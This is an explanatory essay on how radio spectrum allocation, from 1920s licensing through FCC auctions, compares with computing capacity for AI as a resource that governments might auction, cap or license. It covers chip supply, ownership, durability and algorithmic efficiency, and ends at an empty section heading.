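# Radio Spectrum and Computing Capacity: How They Differ as Resources to Allocate

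## How radio spectrum is allocated and what computing capacity consists of

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that carry wireless signals for broadcasting, mobile phones, satellite links and radar. Computing capacity, or compute, is the ability to run calculations, provided by chips in powered data centres. Governments have licensed the use of spectrum for about a century, and many now auction the licences. As developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used more computing capacity, some economists, legislators and campaigners have proposed that governments auction, cap or license it, sometimes using spectrum as a model. How useful that model is depends on what the two resources are and on the problems governments were trying to solve with each method of allocating spectrum.

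### Frequency and interference

A transmitter drives an alternating current through an antenna, which gives off waves that alternate at the same rate. This rate is the frequency, measured in hertz, or cycles per second. A station at 100 megahertz (MHz) sends out waves that cycle 100 million times a second. A gigahertz (GHz) is 1,000 MHz. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) defines the spectrum as the set of these frequencies. Different parts of it suit different uses. Low frequencies travel farther and pass through walls, while high frequencies have more room for the wide channels that carry a lot of data. Megahertz measure both a frequency and the width of a range of frequencies, so when a government sells "160 megahertz," the figure is the width of the spectrum being sold.

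A receiver picks out a station by tuning to its channel and filtering out the rest, but this can't separate two stations on the same channel. The antenna responds to the sum of all the waves that reach it, so if two transmitters in one town send different programmes on one channel at similar strength, they interfere with each other. Listeners to an analogue radio hear a jumble or a whistle, and a digital receiver loses data. Some modern systems can separate overlapping signals by giving each its own code or by using several antennas, but the transmitters generally have to follow a common standard for that to work.

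Signals weaken with distance, so a station several hundred kilometres away can often use the same channel and cause little interference. Transmitters leak some energy into neighbouring channels, so regulators limit power and leave gaps between users. Economists call a resource rivalrous when one party's use prevents or degrades another's. Spectrum is rivalrous only among users who are close enough to one another and use the same or nearby frequencies at the same time.

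### From first come, first served to auctions

In the early 1920s, almost anyone in the United States who applied to the Department of Commerce for a broadcasting licence received one. The first station on a wavelength had the best practical claim to it. In 1925 the department had no room left for new stations and stopped issuing licences, so newcomers began to buy existing stations. The next year a federal court ruled that the secretary of commerce could not make stations keep to their licensed wavelengths, and broadcasters moved to better ones and raised their power. The first-come, first-served system broke down because nobody could stop latecomers from interfering with stations already on the air.

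Congress also prevented early users from claiming their wavelengths as property. An Illinois court had recognised such a claim in November 1926. Weeks later Congress passed a resolution, which appears alongside the *Radio Act of 1927* in the U.S. Code, that denied a licence to any applicant who would not give up all rights based on earlier use. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* followed on 23 February. Congress kept the Act's central sentence when it created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934, and it is still in force as section 301 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, *License for radio communication or transmission of energy*. Its purpose is to keep federal control over all radio channels and to provide "for the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods. A licence creates no right "beyond the terms, conditions, and periods of the license". A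 spectrum licence is thus permission to transmit on given frequencies in a given area for a given period.

Under the 1927 Act and its successor, officials chose the licence holders. The test in the U.S. Code's section on *Licenses* is whether a grant would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". That is little help when two respectable applicants want the same channel in the same city, and in such cases the commission held a comparative hearing, which the FCC describes as a quasi-judicial process for choosing among competing applicants. The general term is comparative selection: officials judge applications against stated criteria. Critics call it a beauty contest. The winner paid nothing for the licence, which could be worth a great deal. Almost from the beginning, as Hazlett recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, academics, newspapers, members of Congress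 and even the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, called for an end to these "giveaways". Hearings gave way because they took years and cost applicants heavily, often to settle differences too small to matter. (The shortage of channels had a second career in the courts, as the ground for imposing public duties on broadcasters, an argument that lawyers call the scarcity doctrine.)

In 1981 Congress let the FCC assign licences by lottery instead. Applicants still had to qualify before the draw, and in one case that stage alone took 20 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). The larger problem was that entering was cheap and licences were valuable, so lotteries attracted people who had, in the FCC's words, "no intention of providing service to the public" and planned to sell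 their licences immediately. Lotteries were replaced because speculators profited from the licences, while the firms that would build networks had to buy them from the speculators.

Congress authorised auctions in the budget act of 1993, in a new section 309(j) of the Communications Act. The power was narrower at first than its fame suggests. As the FCC explained in *Commission Opens Inquiry on Competitive Bidding Process for Report to Congress* (1997), it covered only new licences for which rival applications conflicted, and only services with paying subscribers, which left out ordinary broadcasting. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, Congress set the FCC these goals:

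- to speed new technology and services to the public, rural regions included;
- to increase competition and diversity among licence holders;
- to recover for the public some of the value of the resource;
- to achieve the most efficient use of spectrum.

Auction winners also had to meet build-out requirements, which set deadlines for putting the frequencies to use, so that a rich bidder could not buy them and leave them unused. Congress barred the FCC from basing a finding of public interest solely or mainly on expected auction revenue, though Congress itself has repeatedly counted expected auction receipts in its budgets.

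The first auction opened on 25 July 1994 and sold ten paging licences for $617 million (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*). The service never became profitable because mobile phones soon displaced pagers, but the government had already collected the money. In March 1995 the FCC sold 99 licences for a new generation of mobile phone networks for $7 billion. The Congressional Budget Office later put the receipts from the 1993 law at $27 billion through 2002, far more than it and nearly every other forecaster had predicted.

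The FCC (1999) also told Congress that auctions were faster, taking 233 days on average, compared with 412 for lotteries and 720 for comparative hearings. The same figures had appeared in the commission's 1997 report, which RCR Wireless covered in *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, so they describe only the first few years of auctions. They also count only from the application. The 1999 report said that it normally took a year and a half to two years to get from proposing an auction's rules to depositing the money. Auctions were probably still the fastest of the three methods, since hearings and lotteries needed rules as well, but a government starting from nothing should expect an auction to take longer than 233 days.

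### Herzel, Coase and the argument from scarcity

The idea of selling frequencies is much older than the 1993 law. In the 1940s the radio manufacturer RCA and the broadcaster CBS promoted incompatible systems of colour television, and the FCC had to decide which to allow. According to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, the commission explained in 1947 that consumers could not settle the matter by buying the better product because the band had too few frequencies for more than one system. Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, disputed that reasoning in *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation* (1951) and proposed that the government sell rights to frequencies to the highest bidder. Hazlett and colleagues point out that Herzel got the idea from *The Economics of Control*, the economist Abba Lerner's book on how a socialist state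 could use prices.

The economist Ronald Coase took up the proposal in his 1959 article "The Federal Communications Commission". He criticized a 1943 Supreme Court opinion, which had reasoned that nature fixes the number of stations that can operate without interfering with one another, and that the government therefore has to decide who may broadcast. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that "this, of itself, does not call for government regulation". Nearly everything with a price is scarce, so if scarcity were enough to justify allocation by officials, they would have to allocate farmland and steel as well.

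Coase then separated two questions that the court had treated as one, how to use the airwaves and who gets to use them. However the government defines the rights in a licence, it can sell them instead of giving them away. Radio and television stations were already being sold on the open market with their licences, which was good evidence for this. The money for a licence that the government had given away went to its first holder.

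Coase held that interference caused chaos in the 1920s because property rights in radio were not defined, much as farming would be chaotic if anyone could plant in any field. Once the law defines those rights, users can bargain over them. Suppose station A could earn an extra $100,000 a year by raising its power, but the added interference would cost station B $60,000 in lost advertising. If B has the right to a clear signal, A can pay B $80,000 for its consent, leaving each $20,000 better off. If A has the right to the higher power, B would have to offer at least $100,000 to stop it, which is more than B would lose from the interference. A therefore raises its power in both cases, and the law decides only whether A has to pay B. If the two figures were reversed, A would keep its power low in both cases. On this view, some interference is worth allowing, and the aim is to get the most value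 from the frequencies as a whole.

The bargain depends on clear rights and on negotiation costing less than the $40,000 gain. That is plausible with two stations but may not be with thousands of affected parties. Coase did not assume that bargaining is free. He asked for a fair comparison between markets and regulators, both of which make mistakes and cost money to run. John Leibovitz, who has worked on auctions both at the FCC and as a bidder, told a panel transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024) that in a frictionless economy the government could give spectrum to anyone and trade would move it to the users who value it most. Because trade has transaction costs, it is better for the first sale to get licences to those users directly.

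Regulators, broadcasters and most academic experts treated Coase's proposal as ignorant. New Zealand held the first such auctions in 1989, and dozens of countries have followed. They mostly adopted the auction, and much less of the property regime that Coase wanted with it. Hazlett and colleagues count licence auctions as a textbook success, but complain that governments still decide how much spectrum to release and on what terms, and that auctions may even worsen a scarcity that regulation creates. They advocate private rights in spectrum, but they are right to distinguish selling licences from deciding how much spectrum to release, because selling a fixed number of licences does not show whether that number was right.

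### Bands without exclusive rights

Governments also leave some frequency bands unlicensed. Anyone may transmit in these bands with equipment that meets technical rules, chiefly a limit on power, but nobody is entitled to protection from other users' interference. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth work this way. Low-power signals fade within roughly a building, and Wi-Fi devices wait for a gap before they transmit. The bands get congested where many people live close together, and no user holds a right that another could buy to reduce the congestion.

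Writers on spectrum policy disagree about whether Coase would have approved of unlicensed use. In *Coase and WiFi* (2015), ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects to people who cite him as an authority against all unlicensed use. It argues that he was attacking command and control by officials, and that his economics supports a mix of licensed and unlicensed bands. Hazlett and colleagues reject the stronger claim that smart devices have made property rights in spectrum obsolete. They think it repeats a mistake Coase exposed, which is to compare an imperfect market with an alternative that supposedly has no drawbacks. ITIF is more convincing on Coase's method, which was to compare arrangements case by case. Low-power indoor use is an easy case for unlicensed bands, because negotiating millions of separate bargains would be absurd.

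Open bands make up a significant part of the spectrum. At the Technology Policy Institute panel, Umair Javed of CTIA, the mobile carriers' trade association, estimated that unlicensed and shared spectrum outnumbers licensed spectrum about four to one in the middle frequencies that mobile carriers value highly. Javed was arguing for more licensed spectrum, and his estimate is rough because it combines fully open bands with shared bands, some of which involve licences.

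### US auction authority in late 2026

The FCC can hold auctions only for as long as Congress allows it to. It had held more than 100 by early 2024, raising over $200 billion, but its general authority had lapsed on 9 March 2023, for the first time in 30 years, because Congress could not agree on the terms of an extension. Carriers continued to buy licences from one another during the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service, a budget law restored the authority on 4 July 2025 and extended it until 30 September 2034, except for two bands, 3.1–3.45 GHz and 7.4–8.4 GHz. In that law Congress also ordered the sale of 800 MHz, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to raise more than $85 billion. Most of the spectrum in the targeted range already has users, many of them federal agencies, who must either move or share it with newcomers.

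One auction took place in 2026. Congress had authorised it as a one-off during the lapse, Neenan (2026) reported in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*. It offered 200 licences that the FCC had not permanently assigned in an earlier sale. According to the commission's results for *Auction 113*, 17 bidders qualified and seven won. Bidding closed on 23 June after 72 rounds, at $3.57 billion.

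The first sale under the restored authority will cover 160 MHz in the upper C-band, just above frequencies that mobile carriers bought for 5G in an auction that began in 2020. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* that bidding starts on 27 April 2027 and that the band's present users estimate that moving out will cost $4.33 billion. Telecompaper noted in *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction* that the FCC aims to finish by a legal deadline of 4 July. In a notice on the auction's design, the FCC (2026) proposed an ascending clock, in which the auctioneer raises the price of interchangeable blocks round by round until bidders want no more blocks than are available. The winners then bid for particular frequencies. Other designs, called combinatorial auctions, let bidders bid on packages of items as well as single items.

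### The layers of computing capacity

Computing capacity is a stack of equipment and contracts, often with a different owner at each level. It has no property as simple as a frequency that a regulator could write on a licence.

| Layer | What it is | Usual owner | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A processor that performs many calculations in parallel | The cloud company, AI developer or other buyer | Chips, or H100-equivalents |
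| Server | Several chips with memory, ordinary processors and network links | Usually the owner of the chips | Servers or racks |
| Data centre | A building with cooling, backup power and fibre connections | A technology company, or a landlord who lets space | Megawatts |
| Power connection | Lines and a substation, with a contract to draw electricity up to a limit | The utility owns most of the equipment; the data centre operator holds the contract | Megawatts |
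| Rented time | Use of someone else's chips over a network | The customer owns nothing and pays for use | GPU-hours |

The important chips for AI are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images but which also suit the repetitive arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of them and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Google and Amazon also design chips, largely for their own data centres. A common server holds eight GPUs, and some newer designs join 72 in a single cabinet. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of chips with very fast connections so that they can work on one job. Ten thousand GPUs in one building are therefore more useful for training than the same number spread across a hundred offices.

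Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own many of their data centres and the servers in them. Other companies rent data centres. For example, a specialist cloud company such as CoreWeave may own the chips, lease the building from a landlord, buy electricity through a utility's connection and sell the computing time to an AI developer. A rule about "who holds computing capacity" could refer to any of these four parties.

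Rented computing time is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. A developer who runs 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720,000 GPU-hours. If each cost $2, the total would be $1.44 million. A new chip does far more calculation in an hour than an old one, so rental contracts specify the chip model.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same performance. The H100 is a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and it can perform up to about a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI training. If a chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, 50,000 of them equal 125,000 H100-equivalents. The total depends on how the analyst measures performance. A chip can beat the H100 by a wide margin in arithmetic but by much less in how fast it moves data in and out of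 memory, and memory speed matters most for some AI work.

Megawatts measure the electric power a site can draw, which indicates only roughly how many chips it can run. A server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts at full load, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses raise that to perhaps 1.6 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt connection can support some 60,000 H100s. Later chips perform more operations per unit of energy, so an operator who replaces the H100s with them gets more H100-equivalents from the same building and 100 megawatts.

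## How the two resources differ in supply, ownership, location and durability

When Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, the FCC controlled the frequencies and had licences that nobody yet held and that had no market price. A government that wants to allocate computing capacity must deal with companies that already own the chips, rent them out at a known price and install more every month. The two resources also differ in how they move and age, and in whom their users can harm. Each of these contrasts has exceptions, some of them large.

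| Property | Spectrum | Computing capacity | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Nature fixes the range of frequencies | Factories keep adding to it | Carriers can send more data over the same frequencies; new chip factories take years |
| Ownership | Governments control it and license its use | Private companies own most of it | Carriers trade licences much like property; five companies own most AI chips |
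| Rivalry | Nearby users of one channel interfere with each other | A chip can do only so many calculations an hour | Low-power devices can share a band; customers can take turns on a chip |
| Location | Usable only where the signal reaches | Usable from anywhere with a network connection | Satellite signals cross borders; a finished data centre can't move |
| Durability | Frequencies never wear out | Chips fall behind in a few years | Licences can lose their value; old chips can gain value in a shortage |
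| Units | Megahertz in a given band and area | GPU-hours or H100-equivalents | Neither unit has a constant value |
| Harm to others | Interference with other spectrum users | Mostly harm to people outside the market, if any | Data centres can strain a local power grid |

### Supply

Nature fixes the range of radio frequencies, and higher prices can't extend it. But carriers sell data delivery, and they can deliver more data on the frequencies they already have. Better coding helps, up to a limit that the mathematician Claude Shannon derived in 1948. A channel B hertz wide can carry at most B × log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second without errors, where S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A 20 MHz channel with a ratio of 15 can therefore carry at most 80 million bits a second. To double that, the carrier would have to raise the ratio to 255, which takes 17 times the signal power.

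Building masts closer together usually gains more capacity. If a carrier replaces a town's single mast with four weaker ones, each serving a quarter of the town, all four can use the same 20 MHz. The town gets up to four times the capacity, minus what is lost to interference where the masts' coverage areas meet. Engineers have also opened new bands, such as those above 24 GHz that some 5G networks use. Because carriers can build masts instead of acquiring more spectrum, the cost of masts limits what a licence is worth. A carrier that could handle its extra traffic with either another 20 MHz or $200 million of new masts won't bid much more than $200 million for the licence.

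Computing capacity has no naturally fixed total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

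Most of this growth came from buyers spending more. Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that chip performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, a gain of about 32% a year. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must be nearly doubling every year.

The supply elasticity of AI chips, meaning how much the quantity supplied grows when the price rises, is high over several years and low over several months. An AI chip consists of a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data, joined in an advanced package. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phone makers buy many of the remaining dies, so the chip designers could outbid them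 for some of that capacity. They could gain very little packaging or memory by outbidding other buyers, because AI chips already used nearly all of it.

Packaging supply has since responded quickly to demand. Monthly capacity for the main type rose almost fivefold, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory supply is responding more slowly. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2025 an executive at one of them, Micron, described the gap between demand and supply as the worst in a 25-year career. All three have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, another of the three. Two of SK Hynix's planned sites won't open their cleanrooms or reach volume output until 2028 or 2029, according to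 *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026) by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

Rental prices rose as a result. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of almost 40%, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The index isn't a continuation of the SemiAnalysis series, so the exact rise since March is uncertain, but both sources point to a tight market for a four-year-old chip.

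A scarcity rent is income above the cost of providing something, earned by holding it when its supply can't expand. The holder of a good spectrum licence can collect one for decades. The owner of an H100 chip in 2026 collects something similar, but only until memory makers catch up with demand or a newer chip undercuts it.

### Ownership and the market that already exists

The FCC could auction licences because Congress had already put every channel under federal control and denied users ownership of the channels. A government that wanted to auction existing computing capacity would first have to buy or seize it, or else forbid people to run chips without a permit and then sell the permits. It would have to justify that prohibition before selling exemptions from it.

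Coase wanted rights to radio spectrum to be defined and saleable, as rights to land and labour already were. Governments designed spectrum auctions to imitate such a market, because officials who gave licences away had no reliable way to learn which applicant valued one most. Computing capacity has always had such a market. Whoever buys a chip owns it under ordinary property law and can use it, rent it out by the hour or sell it. If one developer values an hour on an H100 at $3 and another values it at $2, only the first will rent it at $2.74, and no regulator has to choose between them. The best argument for auctioning spectrum was that it lacked a price. Computing capacity already has one, so that argument does not support a government auction of it.

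The market could still be working badly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia had designed the chips that provided over 66% of the capacity in use, and TSMC made nearly all of the leading chips. Companies in such positions can charge well above cost and choose their customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that even buyers with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders. A supplier that decides whose order to fill first is running its own comparative selection, without published criteria. Competition law or better-designed private sales could help, but a cap on total capacity would make the shortage worse.

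Spectrum is also closer to private property in practice than the statute suggests. Carriers buy licences from one another, borrow against them and generally expect to renew them. The government can still set the terms, but it rarely takes frequencies away from a working network without providing compensation or a replacement band.

### Rivalry and exclusion

Both resources are rivalrous, but for different physical reasons. A chip can do a limited number of calculations per second, so capacity that one customer is using isn't available to another. Radio transmissions can interfere with each other. An intruder can ruin a broadcast without going near the broadcaster's equipment, and the broadcaster can't switch the intruder off. The owner of a chip, by contrast, can exclude everyone else with a locked door and a password. Sastry and colleagues point out that even a hacker who gets in is easy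 to expel once the owner notices.

Radio users needed a government to stop them from interfering with one another, as the collapse of the first-come, first-served system in the 1920s showed. Owners of computing capacity rely on the general law against theft and hacking, and need no special agency for this purpose.

Neither resource is always rivalrous. Wi-Fi users share a band, and cloud companies let customers take turns on one chip. Time on either is also perishable, because nobody can store the minutes when a channel is silent or a GPU is idle and use them later.

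### Location and movement

Every country has the whole radio spectrum, so when Canada licenses a band in Toronto, Spain has no less of it. Governments do have to coordinate near borders and for satellites, through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A chip, however, can be in only one place at a time. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Most governments therefore have little of it within their territory.

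A customer doesn't need to be near the chips, though. A signal in optical fibre covers 5,000 kilometres in about 25 milliseconds, a delay that someone typing to a chatbot won't notice, and a training run can take place on another continent. This weakens national control in a way that has no close parallel in mobile telephony. An AI developer in Berlin can rent chips in Norway, but a carrier can't avoid the price of a German licence by using Norwegian frequencies to reach phones in Berlin. Chips are also easy to transport before they are installed, and smugglers have evaded American export controls with many of them. Once a data centre is running, its land and power connection are as fixed in place as a radio mast.

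### Durability and the payoff from hoarding

Frequencies don't wear out, so a band that carried television in 1960 works just as well for mobile data now. Chips can run for years, but they stop being used for the most demanding work much sooner. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that for leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For notable AI models of all sizes, the median was closer to two years.

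This changes the payoff from hoarding, which means holding a resource unused to sell it later at a higher price or to keep it from rivals. Someone who leaves a spectrum licence unused for a year gives up that year's income, but the frequencies are as good as before, and demand for them has probably grown. The winners of the FCC's lotteries could therefore wait for a buyer. Build-out deadlines, or milestones, are meant to prevent this.

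An owner who leaves an H100 idle for a year gives up about $20,600 in rent at the March 2026 price, before electricity and other running costs. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the price of equivalent new hardware also falls by about 24% over that year. Hoarding computing capacity to shut out rivals is harder than hoarding spectrum, because the total amount of computing capacity keeps growing. A carrier that holds 30% of a band keeps that share without buying more, but a company that held 30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2025 and then stopped buying would have held 10% by the end of the year, since the stock tripled.

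A shortage can reverse this for a while. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026, when cloud companies had no chips left to rent on demand, customers who had some refused to give them up even as prices rose. Keeping capacity is rational when one may not be able to get it back. Many of these customers may have been using their chips, so the refusals are weaker evidence of hoarding than an empty frequency band would be. H100 rents also rose, so an owner who waited from late 2025 to March 2026 could sign a better contract, though only after losing months of income. A company that wanted to keep computing capacity from its rivals would probably do better to reserve memory output years ahead, or to hold unused land with a power connection, than to hoard chips.

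Spectrum doesn't wear out, but a licence to use it can also lose value. Companies that bought paging licences in 1994 lost customers to mobile phones, even though their frequencies were still usable.

### What one unit can do

The value of a megahertz depends on its frequency and location. Twenty megahertz at 700 MHz reaches into buildings across a county, while 20 MHz at 28 GHz may cover a few streets. Regulators therefore sell licences for a specific band and area. Blocks within one band are often similar enough that bidders treat them as interchangeable.

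H100-equivalents have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them from the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that in one recent year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If a government had frozen the total in H100-equivalents and chips had improved in the same way, the capacity to run agents would still have grown by about three-quarters.

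Better algorithms change the value of a unit even more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k × log F + b

where F is the number of operations in training, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in the amount of computation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, F can shrink by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

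On that estimate, a training run that needs 36,000 GPU-hours today will need 6,000 in a year and 1,000 in two years on the same chips. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Llama 3.1 family, which implies a 20-fold reduction a year, while the two older families imply fourfold and fivefold reductions. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Efficiency may improve more slowly for running finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

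The gain may also depend on how much computation a developer has. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that a decade of new algorithms made training only about 20 times more efficient at very small scales, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. Much of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, which helps large models far more than small ones. If that pattern holds, a cap low enough to prevent large training runs would, unlike a looser one, also deny developers many of the efficiency gains that would otherwise make the cap less effective.

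Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing capacity perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He also weighs a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a limit on pretraining loss instead of computing capacity. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers couldn't get round such a limit with more efficient algorithms, because it applies to the model itself, but they could still improve the model in the second stage, which the measure doesn't cover.

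Radio engineers also keep increasing how much data a given band can carry, but this causes no trouble for the regulator, because spectrum licences exist to prevent interference between users. If a carrier learns to send twice as much data through its 20 MHz, everyone is better off. A cap on computing capacity, however, is meant to limit what people do with it. Each gain in efficiency lets them do more under the same cap, so the government has to keep lowering it to get the same effect.

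### Harm to others and the cost of a cap

Spectrum users directly harm one another by interfering, so a regulator can do its main job by looking only at the users. An AI developer who runs 10,000 chips doesn't interfere with anyone else's chips. The developer may help bid up the price of memory, which phone and car makers also buy, but memory makers gain what those buyers lose through the higher price. This happens in every market and isn't in itself a reason to ration. Computing can also harm outsiders, since a data centre can strain the local grid and a model can help criminals or cause accidents. The harm from a model depends on what it does, so limiting the quantity of computation is only a rough way to prevent it.

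To see how much this matters for a cap, suppose four buyers each want one unit of a resource and value it at 10, 8, 6 and 3. Surplus is the total value buyers place on the units they get, minus the cost of providing those units, regardless of who pays whom.

In the spectrum example, there are exactly two blocks, which cost nothing to provide. The government sells them in a uniform-price auction, in which every winner pays the same price, here the highest losing bid. The buyers who value a block at 10 and 8 win, and each pays 6. Revenue is 12 and the surplus is 18, the most that two blocks can yield. The auction wastes nothing, because a third buyer would go without under any method.

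Suppose suppliers can build as many units of computing capacity as people want at a cost of 5 each, and competition keeps the price at 5. Three buyers each get a unit. The fourth doesn't, because a unit is worth only 3 to that buyer and would cost 5 to build. The surplus is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

Now the government allows only two units and auctions the permits. A buyer pays 5 for the unit on top of the permit price, so the four buyers would pay at most 5, 3, 1 and nothing for a permit. The permit price settles at 1.

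| Arrangement | Buyers served | Price | Government revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed spectrum blocks, auctioned | 10 and 8 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Computing capacity built at cost 5, no cap | 10, 8 and 6 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Computing capacity with two permits | 10 and 8 | 5, plus 1 for the permit | 2 | 8 |

The cap raises 2 for the government and costs society 1, the surplus the third buyer would have had. It is worthwhile only if the third unit would have harmed other people by more than 1. Permit revenue is no evidence of that, because any binding cap raises money. If each unit does harm of 2, the cap is worthwhile, since the surplus after harm is 8 − 4 = 4 with the cap and 9 − 6 = 3 without it. A fee of 2 per unit would have the same effect, because it would raise the cost to 7 and the third buyer would drop out.

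Renting across borders can undo the benefit. If buyers can rent a unit abroad for 5.50, nobody will pay more than 0.50 for a permit. The third buyer rents abroad, so all three units still run. The surplus falls from 9 to 8.50, and any harm that doesn't depend on location is as large as before.

If a shortage limits factories to two units this year, the price rises to 6 and suppliers earn 1 above cost on each unit. For that year the result resembles the spectrum auction, with two buyers served at a price of 6. But the extra profit gives suppliers a reason to build the third unit, whereas no price can increase the supply of spectrum. A government that took the 2026 memory shortage as proof of a fixed supply, and capped the total to match, would make a temporary shortage permanent.

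### The case that governments can still control it

Governments may still be able to control computing capacity if they have a good reason to. Sastry and colleagues make the strongest case for this, arguing that four features make computing capacity easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

- Large AI systems are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before networking and cooling, and only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.
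- Chips are excludable. Whoever has the chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.
- Computing capacity is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but has no comparable way to measure a researcher's talent.
- The supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips with machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, produces.

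Sastry and colleagues acknowledge gaps in each of these. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. Running a copy of a finished model takes relatively few chips, so the approach works better for training large models than for using them. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, and disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

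The concentration of AI chip supply has also changed since 2024. Huawei, which had to build a separate supply chain after American export controls cut it off from TSMC, accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, and Google's and Amazon's own designs have gained market share. ASML remains the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States and a few allies have influence over ASML and TSMC, so they can still affect most of the world's supply.

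Radio regulators can locate a transmitter whenever it is on, and they can easily measure its bandwidth in megahertz and its power in watts. But thousands of firms can make transmitters, so regulators have to catch offenders after they start transmitting. With chips, a government could act earlier, when the chips are made or sold.

Sastry and colleagues use uranium as a closer precedent. Like chips, uranium is a physical input that governments can count and withhold, whereas the knowledge of how to use it has been much harder to contain. Raw uranium has to be enriched before it is of much use for a bomb. Enrichment requires large plants full of specialised centrifuges, which play a similar role to ASML's machines in chipmaking, and inspectors can track the enriched uranium by weight.

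Enriched uranium is a better comparison than spectrum for tracking AI chips, but a worse one for setting a limit on them. Physics determines how much enriched uranium a bomb of a given design needs, and that amount doesn't fall sixfold in a year. Very few people have an ordinary use for highly enriched uranium, while hospitals, banks and film studios all use AI chips. Nuclear safeguards also don't work by auction or quota. A power company can buy as much reactor fuel as it can use, as long as it meets the safety rules and accounts for the material.

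## Auctionomics and OneChronos: spectrum auction methods in a market for GPU time

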